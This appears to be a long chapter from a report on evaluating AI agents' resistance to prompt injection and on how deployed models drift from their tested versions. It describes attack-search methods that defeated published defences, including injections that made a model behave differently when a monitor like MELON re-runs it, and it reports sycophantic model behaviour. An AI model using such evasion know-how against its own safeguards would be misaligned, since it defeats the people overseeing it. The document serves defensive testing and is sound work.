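An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources in a model's context by authority. The developer's system prompt usually outranks the user's request, which outranks anything a tool returns. Developers teach the model this ranking by training it on conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked one. A supplier's email retrieved by a tool ranks last, so the model should treat "pay this into our new account" as information about what the sender wants, not as an order.

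OpenAI trains its models to resist injections from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while completing their legitimate tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for direct and indirect injections.

SecAlign trains on preferences between answers. Its training examples take shape in four steps:

1. Take an ordinary task with an instruction and some data, such as a request to summarise a product review.
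2. Insert a different instruction into the data.
3. Write one answer that does the original task and another that obeys the inserted instruction.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that the first answer becomes more likely and the second less likely than before training.

With both methods, the model still has to recognise who wrote what, and Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that it often goes by style.

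### Screening text and actions

An input classifier is usually a small model that reads outside text before the agent's model does and estimates how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the harness withholds the text. An action classifier examines each tool call before the harness runs it. Anthropic's auto mode is one example, and *StepGuard* (2026) describes another.

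Training and both kinds of classifier do little against the forged invoice described earlier, because it looks like ordinary business. The classifiers can also overwhelm the clerk with false alarms. Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Only about 1 in 23 flagged emails would be an attack. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also delay more emails from genuine suppliers.

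### Setting up the test

The vendor can test the accounts-payable agent on a copy connected to a dummy bank account:

1. State the attacker's goals as facts that software can check. For example, money reaches an account outside the supplier register, payments for an order exceed the value of the work, an outsider receives order records, or a genuine invoice goes unpaid.
2. Choose the entry routes. Anybody can write an email, the invoice attached to it and a quoted thread. If another company runs one of the tools, its descriptions and results are routes too.
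3. Collect ordinary invoices, including awkward ones, and run them without any attack. Record how many the agent handles correctly.
4. Put each attack inside one of these invoices, reset the systems and run the agent again. Then check the bank's ledger, not the agent's closing message.
5. Repeat all the runs with the defence switched off.

The runs with attacks give the attack success rate. Comparing runs on ordinary invoices with the defence on and off shows how much less useful the defence makes the agent. The vendor needs both measurements, because an agent that refuses every invoice would never pay a fraudster but would also be useless.

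The ordinary invoices should include emails with legitimate requests, such as a supplier asking for a certain reference on the payment. Otherwise, an agent that ignores all supplier requests would look secure in the test, even though it would annoy suppliers in practice. AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks in the StepGuard paper, includes helpful third-party instructions of this kind.

For the rebuilt agent, the vendor should count the reader's mistakes separately from wrongful payments. If 8% of attacks deceive the reader and the payment service stops every resulting payment, the attack success rate is zero. But only the payment service stopped those attacks, so some could succeed if somebody later relaxes its rules.

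### How AgentDojo is built

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several results in earlier sections, follows a similar procedure. It simulates four settings: a bank, a travel service, a Slack team, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. In each, the agent has tools that read and change simulated data.

A test case combines a user task, such as summarising unread emails, with an injection task, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider. The simulated data contain marked slots where outside text would naturally appear, like the body of an email, and the benchmark places the attack in one of them. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, a number that has since grown to more than 900.

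After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data to see whether the email was sent or the money was moved, so no language model has to judge the result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task directly, as a request from the user. If the agent can't complete the harmful task even when the user asks for it, a failed injection isn't evidence that the agent resists injection.

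The original AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple. They are also fixed, so a developer can train a model or tune a filter until the attacks stop working. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-made implementation, so the benchmark is a convenient first check.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built attacks against each of twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output, and the other ten address prompt injection.

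For the defences tested on AgentDojo, the main automated attack was a search:

1. A language model writes several versions of an injection, using earlier attempts and their results.
2. The software places each version in the test case and runs the defended agent.
3. Another model reads the outcome and scores how close the attack came, from 1 to 10.
4. The software keeps a varied set of the best attempts and starts again, up to a limit of 800 tries.

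The results below are for two models. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's stock attack, and "search" means at least one success within the limit. The completion rates cover the whole benchmark, but the attack rates come from a sample of 80 cases.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
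| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers separate trusted from untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
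| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini with no defence show most clearly how testing only with fixed attacks can make a vulnerable model look immune. The stock attack never worked, but the search succeeded in three out of four cases.

SecAlign did no better. Meta's version, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Its training used injections built from templates, in tasks without tool calls, so the search only had to find something outside those templates. The training did slow the attack. Successful searches took a median of 37 tries, compared with 14 for the same Llama model without the training.

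An attacker can exploit the details of a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent normally, then runs it again with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the tool results probably caused it, and MELON blocks the call. The search found injections that told the model to behave differently if it was only summarising. The attack's success rate on the Llama model was 95% when it used knowledge of how MELON works, and 76% when it didn't.

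The classifiers failed because injections can look like ordinary instructions. One that got past Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as company policy for rescheduling meetings. Nothing in it looks hostile unless the reader knows that the company has no such policy. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard also cut the number of completed tasks roughly in half.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, the contestants together broke all 29, the best individual contestant broke 75%, and the search broke 69%.

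These figures are for a persistent attacker who sees the result of each attempt and, when attacking a classifier, its confidence score. The defences may still help against other attackers. In one contest scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Protect AI's detector than without it. Neither comparison gives a reliable estimate, because each rests on one pair of tasks and on participants of varying skill. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

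A fraudster who emails the accounts-payable agent gets less feedback, and every failed forgery might alert the clerk. But the fraudster could practise first, either on a purchased copy of the vendor's product or on a similar agent built on the same model. The vendor should therefore give its testers the details of the defence and let them practise too.

Nasr and colleagues didn't attack CaMeL or other designs that fix the plan in advance, because most of AgentDojo's injections are bound to fail against them. They also skipped the banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for current agents, so the table leaves out the setting closest to accounts payable.

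### New attacks and repeated attempts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar gap earlier. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI and AISI developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

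The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, even though the attackers hadn't tuned them for those settings. This supports the worry that attackers can practise in one setting and then succeed in another.

CAISI then looked at five injection tasks individually. They ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. In the most elaborate one, the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks differed widely. For the accounts-payable agent, an average that combines adding a polite sentence to a reply with paying a stranger would be almost meaningless, so the vendor should report the success rate for each goal separately.

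When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Most benchmarks, including AgentDojo, try each attack only once, so they underestimate the chances of an attacker who can easily resend an email.

### What a number of attempts can establish

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, an attacker who sends 69 emails has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

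The same formula gives an upper limit on the attack success rate when every attempt fails. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A limit of 1% still allows an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 emails. To show with the same confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, the vendor would need about 5,840 attempts with no successes. The limit also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test. GPT-5 Mini's zero in the table above would have given a reassuring limit for the stock attack but no information about the search.

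Attempts are seldom independent, and assuming they are can overestimate or underestimate the chance of a successful attack, depending on the attacker. If 1% of possible emails always fool the agent and the rest never do, resending one email 100 times gives a 1% chance of success, while sending 100 different emails gives 63%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so in some cases the attacks evidently failed however often the attacker tried. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independence predicts, as the searches by Nasr and colleagues did.

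Test cases can also be near-duplicates. The March testers' 500 hostile emails might consist of 20 attack templates, each placed in 25 invoices. If all five wrongful payments came from one template, that template works about 20% of the time, although the reported rate is 1%. An attacker who finds it and sends ten such emails has an 89% chance of getting a payment, assuming independence. Clean results can mislead in the same way. If 300 emails all fail but came from only ten templates, and the template largely decides the outcome, the test is closer to ten attempts than 300. The upper limit on the success rate is then about 26% instead of 1%.

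### The public competition

A public contest brings in more kinds of attack than one team can think of. After running the broader challenge described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan held a contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Their team includes staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and CAISI, so some of them ranked their own employers' models. However, the contest interface hid the models' names from participants.

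Each of the 41 scenarios gave the attacker control of one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. The attacker could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful tool call to aim for. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had made the call, and a language model checked whether its final answer concealed the attack. An agent that obeyed the injection but told the user about it did not count as having failed.

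Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents that called tools directly, such as an accounts-payable agent, were the most vulnerable on average, at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

A skilled attacker with the same information as the participants could do much better than these rates, because the average includes many clumsy attempts. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, and the rates count the rest as failures. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the participants knew more about the conversation and the tools than real attackers do.

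Although Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 0.5%, the successes were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so somebody found a weakness in about a third of them. Successful attacks were harder to find than to repeat. When the researchers replayed them on the model they had come from, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

Attacks that beat resistant models also often worked on others. The 44 stored attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL model never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A vendor building a hard test set should therefore start with attacks that beat the strongest available model and adapt them to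 invoices.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively.

### What developers report for current models

These contest figures describe models from 2025. Newer models resist considerably better in their developers' reports, which combine several kinds of test.

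In July 2026, Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main result, which comes from a benchmark of stored attacks. TechFeed reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra uses 1,810 stored attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. The figures for the older Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 in a browser come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

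| Model | Attacker | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Stored contest attacks | 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stored contest attacks | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, in coding tasks | 1 attempt, safeguards off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same tool and tasks | 1 attempt, safeguards on | 2.09% |
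| Claude Opus 4.8 | Professional testers, in a browser | Safeguards off | About 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stored contest attacks, a larger set | Up to 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average for each attempt | 0.21% |

Astra's attack success rate in the table is about four times Opus 5's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the attack sets differ. That difference could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had a rate over 15 attempts of 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's comparison, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This still suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant, but the two companies may have tested different versions of Sol or used different safeguards.

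Contest participants wrote the stored attacks against earlier models, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5 or Astra, which is a weakness of all fixed attacks. They are much stronger than AgentDojo's stock attack, but their 2.0% success rate is weak evidence of how often a team that spent a week attacking only Opus 5 would succeed. Gray Swan also gives each developer the contest attacks on that developer's models, which the developer can use for training. New attacks on the same models would be a better test.

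GPT-Red does adapt, and its results show a large improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 0.21% on Astra. But OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red. OpenAI's jailbreak tests included an additional attacker that was not used in training, but it describes no such separation for the injection tests. Even if 0.21% is accurate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

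Still, training against an attacker that keeps improving is close to what Nasr and colleagues would recommend. They report that in research on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, and only training that kept searching for new attacks produced real resistance. Astra resisted Gray Swan's attacks better than Sol did, and GPT-Red did not write those attacks, which suggests that some of the resistance carries over to attacks from other sources.

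No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in a browser, which is impressive after the 31% success rate against Opus 4.8. If each of the 129 scenarios were one independent trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about 2.3%. Several attempts in each scenario would tighten the estimate for those scenarios but couldn't show how the model does in new ones.

Google publishes less. A March 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found no absolute attack rates in the company's card for Gemini 3. The best substitute is outside testing by Dziemian and colleagues. When they replayed their stored attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attacks had all succeeded at least once before, so the rates aren't comparable with the other developers' figures either.

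### When the tested harness isn't the one in use

In Opus 4.8's coding results, the safeguards around the model reduced successful attacks from 7.03% to 2.09%. The higher figure applies to a vendor whose API access doesn't include those safeguards. Conversely, a buyer who relies on results that exclude safeguards may overestimate the risk of a finished product that includes them.

The system prompt also affects how often an agent acts without permission. OpenAI tested its models for mistakes, rather than for prompt injection, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and in 7.4% when its instructions included OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Such a policy would help the accounts-payable agent only if somebody answered its questions.

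Test environments are also simpler than real deployments. In Gray Swan's contest, the attack arrived at the end of a prepared conversation, and a language model simulated the results of some tools. A deployed accounts-payable agent might work through 50 emails in a row, with a memory file, two suppliers of the same name and a mail server that truncates long messages. Those conditions would block some attacks and make others possible.

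Testing the real product is therefore better where feasible. The contest now recurs, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has added a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses. The vendor can do the same on a small scale by testing its actual release and replacing only the bank connection.

Automatic scoring needs some checking by hand. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model echo it without exposing a real weakness in the defence. They manually verified the attacks they reported. In their contest, people had to settle appeals where AgentDojo's own checks had failed.

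### What a test report has to state

Someone who reads the March report in October needs enough detail to tell what the number covers and to run the test again. An entry for the accounts-payable agent could look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model snapshot, system prompt, filters, tools and harness, as listed in the record of the tested version |
| Goals | Payment to an unregistered account; overpayment; leak of order records; genuine invoice unpaid |
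| Entry routes | Email body, attached invoice, quoted thread; tool descriptions not tested |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full system prompt and filter settings; saw the result of every attempt |
| Effort | Three testers for five days, plus an automated search of up to 800 tries for each case |
| Safeguards | Input filter and payment limits on; held invoices counted as stopped, with no clerk in the test |
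| Final attack set | 20 templates in 25 invoices each, one attempt per email |
| Successes | 5 wrongful payments in 500 emails, all from one template |
| Usefulness | 970 of 1,000 ordinary invoices handled correctly with the filter, 985 without |
| Scoring | Script compares the dummy bank's ledger with the orders; testers checked every success and 50 failures |

The row on successes should list results separately for each goal and template and include the attempts made during the search. Otherwise a vendor could try 10,000 emails, select 500 mostly harmless ones for the final set and report a 1% success rate. The report should also state that held invoices count as stopped, because a real clerk would release some of them.

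The vendor should keep the attacks and the full transcripts, and restrict who can read them. A developer who has the attacks can train against them, after which a good score on those attacks means little. Similarly, Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and a small set of attacks, but they test models against the full set only on request.

For the same reason, a retest in October needs two sets of emails. The stored March emails show whether the agent's behaviour has changed. New emails written by testers who know about any defences added since March show whether the agent can withstand an attacker now.

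## How a shipped system comes to differ from the tested one

Suppose the vendor reruns the stored March emails in October, and more of them deceive the accounts-payable agent than did in spring. Nobody at the vendor remembers changing anything. The cause could be in the model, in the software around it, at the company that hosts it, or at a reseller in between.

Abraham and Bucknall divide changes after release into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface (the product or host through which a customer reaches the model). Faults and deception can affect any layer, but they need separate treatment because nobody announces them in advance. The last column of the table covers the common precaution of naming a fixed snapshot in the agent's settings instead of an alias.

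| Kind of difference | Example for the accounts-payable agent | Does a fixed snapshot name prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: new snapshot, further training, lower precision | The alias in the vendor's settings moves to a new model in July | Yes for a new snapshot; not always for lower precision |
| System: prompt, filters, tools, routing, reasoning budget | The vendor shortens the system prompt to save money | No |
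| Surface: another product or host | The vendor tests on the developer's API, then moves to a cheaper host | No |
| Fault | A bug makes some servers pick the wrong tokens | No |
| Deception | A reseller answers with a cheaper model | No, because the reseller can return any name it likes |

### New weights under an old name

DeepSeek's API has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months, or a new model about every two months. Customers had to read DeepSeek's notes to find out about the releases. Because the notes were public, these weren't silent updates, which Abraham and Bucknall define as changes that materially affect behaviour without public disclosure.

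The format of a model's name doesn't always show whether the name can later refer to a different version. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model identifiers have had no date but still refer to fixed snapshots.

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that a new version can pass its tests and still behave badly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

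A good test result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows theoretically and experimentally that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update.

A model's numerical precision can change without a new release. The hosting service Together AI runs the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a four-bit number format, while Groq, another host, runs it at a precision it doesn't disclose. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model.

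### The same model with different settings

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. It did this to shorten long waits, and reversed the change on 7 April.
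- On 26 March, it tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's older reasoning once. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added word limits to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

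These changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API. A vendor using the API with its own harness would have been unaffected, while one that built its agent on the SDK could have received all three changes without choosing a different model. The idle-session bug would have been a particular problem for an agent that waits two hours for a clerk and then resumes.

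Anthropic notified users only of the lower reasoning effort. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments kept Anthropic's staff from seeing it. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had been using different builds from the public one. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact version customers receive.

According to InfoQ, Claude Code customer Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it describes largely the same symptoms. A vendor that keeps records of the accounts-payable agent's tool calls could look for a similar shift, such as fewer order lookups before each payment.

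### Tested in one place, used in another

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. LMArena had ranked an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned in its announcement, and not the version people could download. The experimental version ranked second, but when LMArena added the downloadable one, it ranked about 32nd. A developer who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have relied on a test of a model they couldn't get.

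Differences between hosts can be just as hard to notice. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't, even for the same GPT-5 snapshot. Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A vendor that moved to Bedrock could keep its tested model longer, but the filters and serving software around it might differ.

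When a model's weights are open, anyone can run the same files, so the effect of the host is easier to isolate. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 models and then found that they performed inconsistently across hosting companies (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). It published a program for comparing hosts. According to EvalScope, which offers an adapted version, the program sends a host the official test prompts and checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's own API.

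Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a later post from the same company, calls the gap between official and third-party APIs widespread. Many of the odd scores came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token, but others had subtler causes. The post recommends testing with long outputs because they reveal quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot sells access to its official API, so it benefits when customers distrust other hosts, but an engineer working with different software documented the same kind of problem in detail.

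That engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, about 4,000 test requests produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. Three faults in the connection between the model and vLLM caused most of the loss:

1. vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
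2. vLLM converted empty messages into a more complex structure, which the model's template then inserted into the prompt as stray code.
3. Some tool calls had identifiers in a slightly wrong format, and vLLM discarded the whole call.

Fixes to the model's template raised the number of valid calls to roughly 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, many because the model called tools that weren't offered in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that restricts the model's output to the tools on offer, and it also corrects old identifiers before they reach the model. Neither safeguard is part of the weights, so the accounts-payable vendor might lose both if it tested Kimi K2 on the official API and then moved to another host. Its harness should therefore reject any call to a tool it didn't offer, wherever the model runs.

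Callers also can't always explain a difference between routes. *The name is not the model* compares two serving routes for one model name. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt, and this never happened on the other. The caller can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer at the host added it.

### Faults in the serving software

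Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes all the problems to these bugs and denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. After a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so if a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

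Separately, a misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some users who asked a question in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. In late 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token and added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler bug. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations had run beforehand.

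None of these bugs changed the model's weights, so comparing the hash of the model file would not have detected them. The effects also depended on the host. Misrouting peaked at 16% on Anthropic's API, 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A small test by a customer would probably have missed the early stage too. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server and each request is independent, 20 test emails have about a 15% chance of including at least one affected request (1 − 0.992²⁰). If 16% of requests go to a bad server, the chance is about 97%. Sticky routing makes the test less informative, because all 20 emails might go to the same healthy server. In response, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously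 on its production systems.

### Resellers that may serve a different model

Some companies resell access to models that are expensive or unavailable in the customer's country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such a service a shadow API if it bypasses the developer's regional limits, uses its own credentials and doesn't document where it sends requests. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers.

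They then tested eight models on each of three of the services, 24 endpoints in all. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, identified a different model from the one claimed. At another three, the answers matched the claimed model but were unusually far from the official ones.

This is good evidence that some of the endpoints were running a substitute model, but it doesn't prove what any of them ran. In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged endpoints that were running the claimed model 3% of the time. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 such endpoints, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. But the trial used only three claimed models, and the error rate may be higher with others.

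The failures also fall into two groups that support different conclusions. In six cases, the answers resembled those of a weaker model or one without extended reasoning. For example, two services seemed to answer GPT-5 requests with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In the other five, the answers resembled those of a close relative of the requested model, and four of those relatives were larger or newer. A reseller would save nothing by replacing a cheap model with a more expensive one, so careless routing or an error in the test seems more likely than fraud.

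A customer might not notice a cheap substitute in ordinary use. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 42.9% on hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

The largest drop in accuracy occurred at three resellers where the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The model answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly on Google's API but only about 37% through each reseller. The resellers may have changed the prompts or settings, but the cause can't be determined from the measurements. A matching fingerprint is therefore a poor reason to skip testing the system on its actual task.

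Testing through resellers can also distort security research. In one of the jailbreak tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Somebody who tested through a reseller would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it was, and a buyer who relied on that result would have underestimated the risk of using the official API.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many developers' models through one account. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise each model from its answers to 55 questions. When GPT-5 was accessed through OpenAI's own API, the classifier identified 97% of the answers as GPT-5's. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The figure was at least 89% for five of them,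 and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% for the other four.

A low share could result from a smaller reasoning budget rather than another model. Some gateways may also have removed text from the conversation. Near the end of 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, one gateway's model recalled the user's latest stated preference in one of five runs, while the model on the official API did so in all five. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gateway either used a weaker model or silently truncated the history. For the accounts-payable agent, truncation could remove an early note that an invoice is disputed. Two gateways also charged more than their published prices implied, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%.

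Neither audit measures how common substitution is across the market. Zhang and colleagues chose popular services that offered the models they wanted to test, and their findings about identity don't extend to the other 14. Both audits also cover a limited period, so a gateway that passed could have changed its routing the next day.

### How much an outsider can find out

No study has counted how often deployed systems differ from the tested versions. The broadest evidence concerns whether customers could tell if they did. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on their public documents and standard API access, with these results:

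| What the provider offers | Number of providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Documentation of names that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A changelog that flags changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link an API answer to its evaluation | 0 |
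| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |

A safety report can name a model without identifying which released version was tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't state which snapshot produced its results. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

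Chat products are harder to trace than APIs. None of the seven providers that offer both discloses which dated snapshot its chat product uses. A buyer who tries a model in the chat window before ordering an agent built on the API may be trying a different version, with a different prompt and filters.

A provider's terms of service can discourage buyers from checking its model. Cohere was one of the two highest scorers for transparency, but its terms prohibit benchmarking. Five other providers have broader clauses against competing products that could also cover benchmarking. The accounts-payable vendor should therefore get written permission before publishing comparisons of a provider's model.

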